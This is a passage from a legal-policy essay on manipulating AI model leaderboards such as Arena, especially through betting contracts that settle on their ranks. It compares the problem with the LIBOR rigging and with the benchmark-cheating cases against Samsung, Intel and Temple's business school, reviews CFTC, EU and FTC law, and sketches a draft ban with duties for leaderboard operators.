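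According to Foley's list of the charges, the CFTC relied on the parts of Rule 180.1 that cover fraudulent schemes and practices, not the part that specifically covers false statements, although it accused Santos of making misleading statements. That choice could matter for leaderboards because a false vote fits more easily under a ban on schemes than under a ban on false statements, since the voter only clicks a button.

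But the order is a settlement, so no judge tested the CFTC's theory, and another defendant could contest it. The case also leaves open whether Santos would have broken the law if he had bought "No", posted nothing and stayed at home, deciding the outcome of his own bet without misleading anyone. The CFTC stressed that he could influence the event, but it also found misrepresentations, so the order doesn't establish that influence alone is enough.

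### Kalshi's ban on traders with influence

A trader can break Kalshi's own rules without deceiving anyone. Rule 5.17(z), which Akin Gump quotes in full, bars anyone who has any influence on the outcome of an event from trading contracts on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence." The rule covers both direct and indirect influence, even if the trader never uses it.

Kalshi has enforced the rule against two political candidates who bet on their own races. It fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and a candidate in Virginia's Democratic Senate primary $6,229.30, and suspended both for five years. Kalshi did not need to prove that either candidate had lied or moved a price.

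The rule makes sense for a candidate, who can decide the bet by withdrawing from the race, but it works badly for Arena, where anyone with an internet connection can vote. Read literally, it bars every Arena voter from Kalshi's Arena contracts, since even one vote among millions has some influence. It arguably bars everyone else too, because they could vote later. Kalshi can hardly intend this, since the contracts would then have no lawful customers. In practice, the rule probably gives Kalshi discretion to punish voters it finds objectionable, which is useful to the exchange but leaves honest traders with little idea of what is allowed.

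### Four people and the rules that apply to them

No public enforcement case seems to have involved an AI leaderboard contract yet. The answers below apply existing rules to hypothetical cases, and a court might disagree with some of them.

**A bettor who casts false votes.** Carla pays $6,000 on Kalshi for 20,000 "Yes" contracts on a new model, at 30 cents each. She will collect $20,000 if the model finishes first. For two days before Kalshi checks the leaderboard, she votes for the model whenever she recognizes its style, even when the other answer is plainly better.

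Carla is the easiest of the four to charge. With each false vote, she reports a preference she doesn't have, Arena adds it to the score, and other traders rely on the result. The CFTC could call this a fraudulent scheme connected with a swap. Her lawyer might reply that she deceived only Arena, which wasn't trading, but that defense seems weak because she deceived Arena in order to take money from the people on the other side of her bet. Neil Phillips's currency trades also took place outside the contract he was trying to win.

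Under Rule 180.1 the CFTC would have to show that the trader cast the votes and that they were false. This is much harder than showing that the votes changed the ranking, which the rule does not require. To link the trader to the votes, someone would have to match Kalshi's records of who holds its contracts with Arena's voting records, because neither company has both.

David uses Arena for work most days and always votes for the answer he prefers. He also owns 500 contracts on a Claude model. Rule 180.1 shouldn't apply to him because he has misled no one, but he appears to break Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z), and Kalshi could fine him.

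David's case gets harder if the bet changes how he votes. Suppose he casts 300 extra honest votes on the last evening but skips every battle in which he prefers a rival's answer. This looks like open-market manipulation, with real votes in place of real trades. A regulator could argue that his selection misleads people by slanting the total, even though no single vote is misleading. That argument is uncertain under current law, and proving it would require evidence of the votes he chose not to cast.

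**A lab employee who bets on an unreleased model.** Erin works at an AI company. She knows its next model has done very well in private tests and will appear on Arena four days before the monthly check. She buys contracts on her employer at 15 cents.

This is insider trading, and there is a close precedent. The CFTC and federal prosecutors in New York brought parallel cases accusing Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, of using internal search data to trade event contracts on Google's "Year in Search" rankings. They brought similar cases against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Akin Gump, both cases rest on the claim that the trader took confidential information and breached a duty to its source. Erin owes her employer that kind of duty. Kalshi's rules would probably prohibit her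 trade as well, because the Solflare listing bars trading by anyone with material non-public information and by employees of the settlement source.

The result may be different if the company places the bet itself. It owns the information, so it breaches no duty by using it, and as Akin Gump pointed out about Santos, there is nobody to misappropriate the information from. Since Rule 180.1 creates no general duty to disclose, a lab that bought contracts on its own model and said nothing might not have committed fraud, although on Kalshi it would clearly break Rule 5.17(z). An ordinary Arena user who guesses from a codenamed model's style that a new release is coming is in an even better position, because he worked it out for himself.

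A lab can game a leaderboard without holding a contract that settles on it. For example, a company might test 20 private versions of a model, publish the best score and take first place without ever having traded on Kalshi or Polymarket. Bettors who backed its rival would lose their money.

Rule 5.17(z) doesn't apply, because it restricts traders. Rule 180.1 doesn't expressly require the deceiver to hold a contract, but the deception must be connected with a swap and must be intentional or reckless. The company can say that it wanted customers and headlines and gave no thought to bettors, and this will usually be true. The CFTC's case would therefore be weak, though it might be stronger with an email in which an executive discusses the betting odds, or with proof that the company knew traders were relying on a specific false claim.

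So the betting contracts make manipulation law apply to Carla and Erin, individuals with a few thousand dollars at stake, but largely not to the companies with the most influence over the ranking.

### Bets outside the United States

Most of the trading takes place on Polymarket. In January 2022 the CFTC fined it $1.4 million for running an unregistered market, and Polymarket then closed its main platform to Americans. It has since gained a registered US exchange. The large monthly volumes above are for the main platform, which DeFi Rate lists separately from Polymarket US.

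Kalshi's rulebook binds only people who trade on Kalshi, so Carla could avoid Rule 5.17(z) by betting elsewhere. Federal law is harder to avoid, because the Commodity Exchange Act's provisions on swaps extend to activity abroad that has a direct and significant connection with US commerce or violates CFTC rules against evasion. If Carla lives in Ohio, casts her votes there and disguises her location to use the offshore platform, much of her conduct takes place in the United States, and the platform's location gives her little protection.

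A case against a bettor in Singapore who wins money only from other foreigners would probably be harder. The CFTC could point out that the false votes went to an American company and altered a ranking of mostly American products. But it is debatable whether that makes the connection direct and significant, since everyone who lost money was abroad. The agency would also have to identify the bettor behind a cryptocurrency account and collect the penalty. Arena's own filters are likely to do more than US law to stop false votes from abroad.

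### What the CFTC requires of exchanges

The CFTC can also act before anyone cheats, by keeping easily manipulated contracts off the market. Core Principle 3 of the Commodity Exchange Act allows registered exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation." Core Principle 4 requires them to be able to prevent manipulation and disruptions of settlement, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)*. Core Principle 2 requires them to detect and investigate violations of their own rules, as the consulting firm Brattle notes in *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026).

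In practice the exchange makes the first judgment itself. For both of its 2024 Arena contracts, Kalshi sent the CFTC a short notice certifying that the contract complied with the law. The public part of each notice contains only a few sentences about AI. Kalshi put its analysis of the settlement source and the core principles in confidential appendices, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered false votes.

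Twelve senators wrote to CFTC chairman Michael Selig about insider trading and manipulation after one trader received a payoff of more than $400,000 on an event contract. On March 12, 2026, the agency issued guidance asking exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The law firm Katten notes that the CFTC also reminded exchanges of their duty to monitor trading in real time.

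Akin Gump points out that the CFTC worries most about contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group. The contract on Santos's attendance was an extreme case. An Arena ranking looks safer because it rests on millions of votes from strangers, but a new model may have only a few thousand votes when the market settles. Arena's staff can also change the scoring method, as they did in May 2026. Kalshi partly addresses this risk by banning employees of the settlement source from trading. Whether the contract is "readily" open to manipulation depends mainly on how well Arena filters votes, which neither traders nor the public can check.

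A rule that the CFTC approved on December 4, 2026, will probably make little difference to these contracts. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) explains that the CFTC first asks whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct, and then whether it is contrary to the public interest. "Gaming" here means games and gambling, not gaming a leaderboard. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), a contract involves one of these activities only if its settlement depends on something that happens in that activity. A ranking of chatbots almost certainly falls outside the list, so Core Principle 3 is the main federal limit on listing contracts that settle on one.

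Two less prominent measures may matter more. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that from January 29, 2027, exchanges will report event contracts under the same system as futures and will have to collect data on traders' identities. That would give investigators half of what they need to catch someone like Carla, but Arena would still have to supply the rest.

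The CFTC has also proposed to explicitly include event contracts in the definition of a swap, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026). The agency already treats them as swaps, as it did in Santos's case, but several states are fighting it over whether sports contracts are gambling. If a court ruled that a contract on Arena's ranking was not a swap, the CFTC could lose its clearest basis for applying Rule 180.1 to the people who trade it.

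Exchanges could also make the contracts harder to rig without any new rule. Kalshi could settle on a model's average rank over two weeks instead of its rank at 10:00 on one morning, or wait several days before paying so that Arena had time to remove suspicious votes. Traders would get their money later, but anyone casting false votes would have to keep casting them and avoid detection for much longer.

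## The case for treating leaderboards like financial benchmarks

An Arena score resembles a financial benchmark, such as an average interest rate or a stock index. The operator calculates it from many inputs that outsiders can't check, but businesses and investors still rely on it. Some of the inputs also come from people who can profit from the result, since AI companies choose which version of a model to enter and people who have bet on the rankings can vote.

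If leaderboards resemble financial benchmarks closely enough, lawmakers could avoid arguing about whether a rank is like a price. After a scandal over LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, several governments made rigging a benchmark a separate offense from rigging a market.

### How banks rigged LIBOR

LIBOR was supposed to show what it cost large banks to borrow from each other. The British Bankers' Association, a trade group for the banks, ran it. A company's loan might charge "LIBOR plus 2%", so its interest payments rose and fell with the benchmark. In 2012, contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on LIBOR, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025).

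Just before 11:00 a.m. every business day, each bank on a panel submitted "the rate at which it could borrow funds" from other banks. The dollar panel had 16 banks. The association's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and published the average of the other eight. Submitters often had to use their judgment, because a bank might not have borrowed anything that morning or might have had offers at several rates.

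During the financial crisis, some banks understated their borrowing costs, a practice called lowballing, because a high figure would have suggested that other banks thought they were in trouble. Banks also raised or lowered the costs they reported to make money on derivatives, contracts whose payments depended on LIBOR.

In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the colleague in London who submitted the bank's dollar rates. The traders were due to receive interest at one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion. "WE WOULD PREFER IT HIGHER," Connolly wrote. The colleague had planned to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295%. The other seven figures that counted were all 4.29%, so the published rate rose by an eighth of the difference, to about 4.29063%. Over one month, that added roughly $7,800 to the interest on $15 billion, which the people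 on the other side of the trades had to pay.

Discarding the extreme figures gave LIBOR less protection than it seems to. Suppose 16 banks submit 4.21%, 4.22% and so on up to 4.36%. The middle eight run from 4.25% to 4.32% and average 4.285%. If the bank at 4.25% submits 4.40% instead, the agent discards that figure as too high, but the middle eight now run from 4.26% to 4.33%. This raises LIBOR by a hundredth of a percentage point, to 4.295%.

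Lowballing is the closer parallel to what AI companies might do. A bank that lowballed wanted to look healthier than it was, and it could benefit without a bet on LIBOR. A lab that practices selective disclosure has a similar motive. The lab's influence is less direct, because strangers vote on the model it supplies, whereas a bank submitted its own number.

### Large fines and failed prosecutions

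The US Justice Department's investigations led to about $8.5 billion in fines and penalties from banks, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2022). Deutsche Bank alone agreed in 2015 to pay $2.5 billion, according to JD Supra. The European Commission treated some of the conduct as a cartel and settled with eight institutions for €1.7 billion in 2013. *Tail Wagging the Dog*, an article on those cases, argues that competition law was a poor fit and that regulators should use market rules designed for the purpose.

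Prosecutors had less success against individuals. Britain's Serious Fraud Office charged 20 people with manipulating LIBOR or its euro equivalent. Two pleaded guilty, juries convicted seven, and 11 were acquitted. Higher courts later threw out some convictions in both countries.

Connolly and another Deutsche Bank trader, Gavin Black, were convicted of fraud in New York in 2018, but the Second Circuit reversed the convictions in 2022. According to Justia's summary, *United States v. Connolly* (2022), prosecutors had no evidence that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted, so they hadn't proved those rates were false. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the court rejected the government's assumption that there was one true rate at any given moment. If Deutsche Bank could have borrowed at either 4.29% or 4.295%, submitting the more profitable figure wasn't a lie.

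Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. A London jury convicted him in 2015, and he was sentenced to 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11. He admitted asking submitters to pick figures that helped his trades, but said he only asked for figures within the range of rates they could honestly give. The trial judge told the jury that a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine.

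The UK Supreme Court ruled in July 2025 that this was wrong and quashed the convictions of Hayes and a Barclays trader, Carlo Palombo. The court held that a LIBOR submission was an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter didn't hold that opinion. A selfish motive might be good evidence that they didn't, but the jury had to decide. The court also said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted the two men. The Serious Fraud Office will not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

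Savarese, Anders and colleagues point out in *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions* that the Justice Department had collected billions of dollars in fines before any court could test its theory. The fines are therefore weak evidence of what the law prohibited.

The two decisions suggest that a ban on false submissions can be only as strict as the question submitters are asked. The bankers' association asked for a rate at which a bank *could* borrow, and often there were several. Similarly, if a leaderboard invites companies to enter "a model" and one enters an unusually chatty version that it never sells, it has arguably given a true answer to a loose question. If the rules had asked for the version on sale, the same entry would have been false. Operators can fix this by writing more precise rules, and a legal ban would be hard to enforce until they did.

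### The laws that followed

The men charged over LIBOR in Britain faced a general offense, conspiracy to defraud, because no specific one existed. Parliament created one in section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012. A person commits it by making a false or misleading statement in the course of arrangements for setting a benchmark, intending that someone use the statement to set the benchmark. The person must know that the statement is false or misleading, or be reckless about whether it is. Prosecutors needn't show that anyone traded or lost money. But they must show that the statement was false or misleading, so Hayes's defense would probably still be available.

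The European Union went further in *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation. Article 12(1)(d) bans false or misleading inputs to a benchmark if the person providing them knew or ought to have known they were false or misleading, and also bans "any other behaviour which manipulates the calculation of a benchmark." Those words might cover Connolly's adjustment of 0.005 percentage points even if 4.295% was an honest answer. According to the preamble, the ban should extend to benchmarks available free on the internet, and to tampering with a benchmark's method as well as its data.

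The EU also regulated the organizations that produce benchmarks. Its *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), usually called the Benchmarks Regulation, requires them to manage conflicts of interest, check their data, keep records, publish their methods and report suspected manipulation. In January 2026 the EU sharply reduced the regulation's scope, and most of these duties now apply only to benchmarks classed as critical or significant and to two kinds of climate benchmark. The rules for those still covered have become more detailed. ADVISORI's *The EU Benchmarks Regulation Tightens Again* describes new guidelines on internal controls that took effect in October 2026.

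IOSCO, the association of the world's securities regulators, set the international standard in July 2013, when it published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. The principles aren't binding law, but they address many of the same subjects as the EU's duties, including governance, data quality, methods and accountability. During IOSCO's consultation on them, Competition Policy International published a response urging that benchmarks be based on actual transactions wherever possible, because transactions are harder to fake than quotes.

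Banks were making fewer of the loans that LIBOR was meant to measure, so the rates they submitted had little to support them. According to Econ One, a consulting firm, this made LIBOR easier to manipulate and harder to verify, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority decided to end it. By 2024 LIBOR was no longer in use. The main US replacement, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans secured by Treasury debt, though Econ One warns that the new rates have weaknesses of their own.

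The nearest equivalent for AI would be to rank models by paid usage. That would be more expensive to fake than votes, but it would measure something different. A cheap model from a company with a large sales force could rank first without being especially good.

### Why benchmarks might need special rules

Two American law professors, Andrew Verstein and Gina-Gail Fletcher, have made the fullest arguments that rigging a benchmark differs from ordinary market manipulation. Both wrote about finance, not AI, so this section goes beyond their claims when it applies their arguments to leaderboards.

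In *Benchmark Manipulation*, Verstein (2015) responds to Fischel and Ross's objection that trading to move a price usually defeats itself. He argues that manipulators usually don't need to move the whole market. For example, a leading currency benchmark used trades from only one venue during a two-minute window, so a trader could buy aggressively there and sell elsewhere. Through a chain of formulas and contracts, a few cheese traders in Chicago effectively set the price of milk across the US.

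In his account, how easily someone can distort a benchmark depends on how concentrated its data are and how much choice people have about what to contribute. On Arena, that makes new models the weak point, because they have the fewest votes.

Verstein describes a trader who trades at the same prices on Monday and Tuesday but reports only Tuesday's trades to the benchmark. The reports are all true, but they bias the benchmark. He thinks this is arguably legal, because traders often have no duty to report. Selective disclosure on a leaderboard works the same way, and a law against false statements would be hard to apply to it. Verstein concludes that courts and regulators should stop requiring proof of fraud in manipulation cases and treat benchmark manipulation as a distinct kind of abuse.

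Fletcher (2017), in *Benchmark Regulation*, argues that prosecuting people after they manipulate a benchmark cannot solve the problem. She explains in an earlier summary, *Benchmark Regulation in the U.S.* (2016), that the companies that contribute data to a benchmark are also its main users, so the conflict of interest is built in. Traders keep using a distorted benchmark because everyone else does. She proposes an industry body that would write and enforce rules, supervised by a regulator such as the SEC or CFTC.

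Her argument only partly applies to leaderboards. AI companies supply the models and then advertise their ranks, but most people who vote on Arena presumably have no money at stake, unlike the banks that set LIBOR.

Verstein is more skeptical of heavy regulation and thinks proposals to extensively regulate benchmark production rest on a misunderstanding of how people manipulate benchmarks. Another law professor, Sue Guan, argues in *How Benchmark Competition Would Benefit Financial Markets* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) that no benchmark can be completely immune to manipulation and that trying to make one so would be extremely expensive. The operator of one currency benchmark lengthened its sampling window, for example, which may have made the rate less useful to the people relying on it. Guan would rather have several competing benchmarks than one dominant one.

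Competition among benchmarks should work better for AI leaderboards than for interest rates. A loan contract normally has to name one rate, but a company choosing a chatbot can check five rankings in an afternoon and be suspicious of a model that does well on only one.

### A draft ban and a set of duties

The text below illustrates what a law for leaderboards might look like. It adapts section 91, Article 12(1)(d) and the Benchmarks Regulation, and no legislature is considering it. Each term in bold would need a new definition.

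The proposed rule would prohibit a person from giving the operator of a covered leaderboard a false or misleading input, intending the operator to use it in calculating a score, if the person knows that the input is false or misleading or is reckless about whether it is. It would also prohibit intentionally manipulating the calculation of a score on such a leaderboard in any other way. Genuinely improving a model would not count as manipulation, even if the developer's aim is a higher score.

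| Term | Why existing definitions don't work | A possible definition |
|---|---|---|
| Covered leaderboard | EU law defines a benchmark by its use in finance | A regularly updated public ranking of AI models that its operator knows, or should know, people use to buy, invest or settle contracts |
| Input | The EU's "input data" means prices and other values | A vote, a test result, a model entered for ranking, or information about any of these |
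| False or misleading | A LIBOR submission was an opinion about a rate | For a vote, not reporting the voter's preference; for a model, differing in an important way from the one named |
| Manipulate | Article 12(1)(d) uses the word without defining it | To move a score without a matching change in what it is meant to measure |
| Genuinely improving | Financial benchmarks don't rank products that their makers can improve | Making a change whose benefit remains on new questions or with different voters |
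| Model | A company may change a product often without renaming it | A particular trained system, together with its instructions and settings |

The first rule uses the British standard of recklessness rather than the EU's "ought to have known" standard, which makes sense for a bank with a compliance department but could punish a teenager who votes carelessly on a website. The second rule requires intent because it covers conduct that involves no false input. Without the third rule, the second could threaten ordinary product improvement.

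Operators of covered leaderboards would have duties too:

1. Publish all financial ties to the companies they rank, and keep the staff who sell services to those companies away from the calculation of scores.
2. Check that a model entered under a product's name is the one customers get.
3. Publish the number of **private versions** each developer tested, with their scores.
4. Give notice of any **material change** to the scoring method, and publish the comments they receive.
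5. Keep all inputs for five years, including discarded votes and the reasons for discarding them.
6. Give complaints to staff who had no part in the decision.
7. Report suspected manipulation to the **regulator**.

Most of these duties have close counterparts in the Benchmarks Regulation. The third is largely new, and it would do the most to limit selective disclosure. If Meta had tested 27 private versions under such a rule, readers would have seen all 27 scores. The law would have to define "private version", because a developer may save hundreds of copies of a model during training. Counting only the copies that received votes would be workable.

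The first duty addresses a problem that Arena shares with LIBOR. The bankers' association represented the banks whose figures it collected, and Arena sells evaluations to the labs it ranks. This doesn't show that Arena favors its customers, but outsiders have little way of checking whether it does.

The fourth involves a trade-off. When Arena found two biases in its votes in May 2026, a consultation would have kept scores it knew were skewed on display for longer. The Benchmarks Regulation lets each operator define a material change, as long as it publishes the definition, and a leaderboard law could do the same with an exception for urgent corrections. The seventh would require Congress to choose a regulator. The FTC is probably the most natural choice, since the SEC and CFTC have no general authority over claims about software.

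Leaderboard rules should not copy the Benchmarks Regulation's requirement that the data behind a benchmark be verifiable. Nobody can verify which of two answers a stranger preferred, so this requirement, read strictly, would make Arena's whole method unlawful. Making every voter prove who they are would not help much either. It might stop some cheating, but it would also put off honest voters, and with fewer honest votes, each false one would move the score further.

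### Does it matter that a rank prices no contract?

The most serious objection to this comparison is that LIBOR determined what people owed, while a leaderboard only gives them information. Verstein himself makes this distinction, calling a benchmark "hardwired" when a contract or law depends on it and describing other uses as "soft". A renter who checks interest rates before deciding whether to buy a house makes soft use of a benchmark, and can ignore it if it looks wrong.

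Customers don't have to buy the model that ranks first on Arena, but people bound by a hardwired benchmark don't have that choice. In a case from the 1970s that Verstein discusses, Gulf Oil had agreed to sell fuel to Eastern Airlines at a price tied to a published oil benchmark. Market prices soared while the benchmark hardly moved, until Gulf was supplying fuel at less than half of what it was worth. The court held Gulf to the contract anyway.

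EU law has a similar limit. Both regulations define a benchmark partly by its use in finance, and under the Market Abuse Regulation the figure must determine a payment under a financial instrument or the instrument's value. Lawmakers wrote in that regulation's preamble that extending the rules to conduct that doesn't involve financial instruments would be neither appropriate nor practicable. The lawmakers who wrote this model for the draft ban had therefore considered how far their rules should reach, and they stopped well short of product rankings.

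A supporter of the ban can reply that some contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket settle on Arena's rankings, and that these contracts depend on the ranking as directly as others did on LIBOR. But traders bet only a few million dollars a month on them, a tiny amount compared with LIBOR contracts. The EU has just exempted most financial benchmarks from most of its benchmark duties because they are not important enough. It would be odd to impose all of those duties on a leaderboard over such small bets.

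Another reply is that soft uses can become hard ones. Credit ratings began as opinions about which bonds were safe. Regulators then required banks and insurers to hold highly rated assets, and Verstein argues that ratings did the most damage after that. The same could happen to leaderboards if a government agency bought only from the top ten models, or if an investor agreed to give a lab more money when its model reached first place. Britain and the EU wrote their bans on benchmark manipulation after a scandal, and it would be easier to have a ban for leaderboards ready before one.

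The objection still has force, mainly because courts would struggle to set damages or a proportionate fine without a measurable loss. The cost of Deutsche Bank's altered submission can be calculated almost to the dollar, but nobody can say what a lab lost by finishing second, since its customers may have had many reasons for choosing another model.

A reasonable compromise would be to narrow the draft's definition of a covered leaderboard to those whose operators know, or should know, that contracts or legal rules depend on their rankings. The Benchmarks Regulation similarly exempts the provider of an index who doesn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that others use it in finance. The narrower definition would cover Arena, because Arena has publicly disputed a story about someone rigging its votes to win bets, but not a university group that posts test scores for other researchers.

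The two-part ban could apply to every covered leaderboard, while the costlier operator duties could apply only where much more money depends on the result. This approach would leave out most people who rely on leaderboards, including a business that buys a disappointing model because of its rank. That business's complaint is that a seller misled it about a product, which fraud and advertising law already cover.

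## The case for relying on fraud and advertising law

Existing fraud and advertising law may make a special rule for leaderboards unnecessary. On this view, gaming is wrong because of the false claim a seller makes to buyers or investors, and nobody has to work out what an undistorted score would have been.

### Skeptics of manipulation law

The best-known argument against manipulation law comes from Daniel Fischel and David Ross, who worried that it would deter useful trades. They thought nobody had ever defined manipulation satisfactorily and that the law should abandon the concept. As Yadlin (2001) summarizes their reasoning in *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?*, fraud requires bad conduct as well as a bad intention, and a trader who buys real shares with real money has done nothing bad. Fictitious trades are different because they are false. On this view, Ana's wash trade would be fraud, but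 Ben's purchases just before the close would not.

They also raised practical objections. They expected most manipulation by real trades to be self-defeating, and they argued that such trades barely move prices and that courts can't reliably tell manipulators from investors.

Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, dispute much of this. Dealers raise their prices when someone buys because an anonymous buyer may know something they don't, so real trades do move the market. A manipulator can profit if his purchases push the price up more than his later sales push it down. This is more likely just before a company announces its earnings, when dealers are especially wary of buyers with inside information. They add that moving a price can pay even when the trades lose money. In Mulheren's case, the higher price brought Boesky and Icahn almost $1.7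 million more.

These replies are even stronger for leaderboards, which neither side was writing about. A stock manipulator eventually has to sell, which pushes the price back down, but someone who casts a false vote never has to take it back. The rewards for a high rank, such as sales, publicity and winning bets, come almost entirely from outside the leaderboard. Gaming a ranking is therefore much less likely to defeat itself than manipulating a stock.

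The difficulty of judging intent is a better argument. Fox and colleagues also worry about deterring useful trades, but they think some manipulators reveal their intent, for example by first testing the market with small orders. If a manipulator's trades look exactly like an honest investor's, Fox and colleagues would punish him only on direct evidence of his purpose, such as an email. A lab that trains a model to please Arena's voters can likewise look exactly like one improving its product. Fraud and advertising law partly avoids this problem, because a court can compare what the lab told its customers with what it sold them.

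Yadlin takes a middle position, treating a trade as a message to the market. A trader who pushes up a stock because he thinks it is too cheap sends a true message, so Yadlin wouldn't call it fraud. He studied 45 stocks from Israeli manipulation indictments and found that the 22 most liquid later did significantly better than expected. The sample is small, and it is weak evidence of what any particular defendant believed. But the principle works well for Arena, where someone who always votes for Claude because he prefers its answers moves the ranking without deceiving anyone.

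### The laws against false claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. Advertisers also need evidence for their factual claims before they make them. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and customers can't sue under it, so they have to use state laws such as California's Unfair Competition Law.

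Since October 2024 a separate FTC rule has banned fake consumer reviews, including reviews from people who don't exist or who misrepresent their experience with a product. Businesses may not write, buy or sell such reviews, and a rating without text can count as a review. Courts can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

The Lanham Act, a federal trademark law, lets a company sue over false or misleading statements of fact in another company's advertising. The suing company must show that the statement deceived a substantial share of the audience or was likely to, that it mattered to buyers, and that the suing company lost sales or suffered damage to its reputation as a result. If an advertisement cites a test, a competitor can also win by showing that the test doesn't prove what the advertisement claims.

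Wire fraud is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally took part in a scheme to get money or property through important falsehoods and used interstate communications, such as the internet, to carry it out.

Lies to investors can violate section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. An investor who sues must show that a company made an important false statement with scienter (intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness) in connection with a purchase or sale of its securities, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result. These rules cover private companies that sell shares as well as publicly traded ones.

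Exaggerating what a company's AI can do, or how much AI it uses, is called "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with misrepresenting their use of AI, and obtained $400,000 in penalties. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases, counts more than a dozen FTC actions over AI since late 2024.

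### Rigged tests for chips and phones

Companies were gaming benchmarks long before chatbots existed. According to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, people who had bought computers with Intel's Pentium 4 processor alleged in *Skold v. Intel* that the company had secretly written benchmarks that favored its chip and released them as the work of an "independent third-party." They also accused Hewlett-Packard of helping.

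The Register (2014) reported that both companies denied the claims and maintained that the benchmarks were entirely fair. According to Top Class Actions, they fought the case for nearly ten years and in 2013 failed in a last attempt to have it dismissed. The 2014 settlement offered buyers $15 each and included a $4 million donation.

*Norcia v. Samsung* concerned the Galaxy S4, a phone that behaved differently during tests. Testers found that it could detect when a benchmarking app was running and raise its clock speed by about 11%, from 480 to 532 MHz, according to 9to5Google's *Samsung will have to pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 over false benchmark* (2019). Jorstad (2014) reported that the plaintiff had bought the phone after reading reviews that described its benchmark results.

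A judge threw out some of the benchmark claims in 2015 but allowed the argument that Samsung should have told customers what it was doing. By the time the parties settled, the only remaining claim was that Samsung's silence was "unfair" under California law. News reports put the settlement at $13.4 million, but $10.6 million of that was the estimated value of court-ordered changes to Samsung's conduct, according to Android Authority's *Samsung will pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 for benchmark cheating* (2019). The cash fund was $2.8 million for about 367,000 buyers, according to Midpage's *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America, LLC*. If every buyer had claimed, the fund could have paid each at most $7.63, before subtracting lawyers' fees.

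Samsung's conduct closely resembles substituting a different model for testing, since reviewers measured performance that customers didn't get in ordinary use. But because both companies settled, neither case established that rigging a benchmark is illegal. Both cases were also very slow. The Galaxy S4 went on sale in 2013, and the court was still dealing with the settlement in July 2021.

### A business school's false data

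The most useful precedent is the criminal case against Moshe Porat, dean of Temple University's business school from 1996 to 2018. The facts come from *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (2023), in which the Third Circuit upheld his conviction.

Porat and two employees worked out how the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* calculated its rankings, then sent it false data. For example, they reported that every student in the online MBA program had taken the standard admissions test, when far fewer had. The program rose from ninth place to first and stayed there for four years. The part-time MBA rose from 53rd to seventh. Porat promoted the ranks on billboards and in emails, and told graduates that a diploma was "like a share of stock in an enterprise" and was rising in value.

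Enrollment in the two programs grew from 221 to 530 in three years, and prosecutors estimated that this growth was worth nearly $40 million in tuition. After the school admitted in 2018 that the data was false, both programs fell to 41st place and enrollment collapsed. A jury convicted Porat of wire fraud and conspiracy in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won't review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple* (2025) reported that the Court declined to hear his case in June 2025.

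Porat argued that a ranking isn't property, but the court answered that the tuition money he sought through it was. The same reasoning would allow wire fraud charges for rigging an AI leaderboard if the aim was to get customers' money, even though nobody owns a place on the leaderboard. The court also held that Porat could be guilty without receiving the money himself, so an employee who rigs a score to increase a lab's sales could be guilty without earning a bonus.

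Porat also argued that he had deceived the magazine but taken money from students. The Third Circuit held that the person deceived and the person who loses money can be different, and most federal appeals courts that have considered the question agree. The Ninth Circuit requires them to be the same, and it covers California, where Arena and many leading labs are based. The disagreement made no difference in Porat's case, because he had also advertised the false ranks directly to students. A lab that misled only Arena and left journalists to report the result would have a better defense in the Ninth Circuit than in the Third.

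Porat also claimed that his students got the education they paid for. The court disagreed, partly because a degree's future value depends on the school's reputation, so the rank was part of what the students were buying. This reasoning is harder to apply to chatbots, because a business that uses a model to answer customers' emails cares how well it writes them and gains nothing if other people admire the model's rank. In a separate opinion, Judge Cheryl Krause warned prosecutors against using the fraud statutes to police business ethics, and noted that buyers who got exactly what they paid for haven't lost any property.

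The defense that the buyer suffered no economic loss became weaker in May 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that someone who obtains money through an important lie can be guilty of wire fraud without intending to cause such a loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the lie mattered to the buyer.

### Rankings for sale

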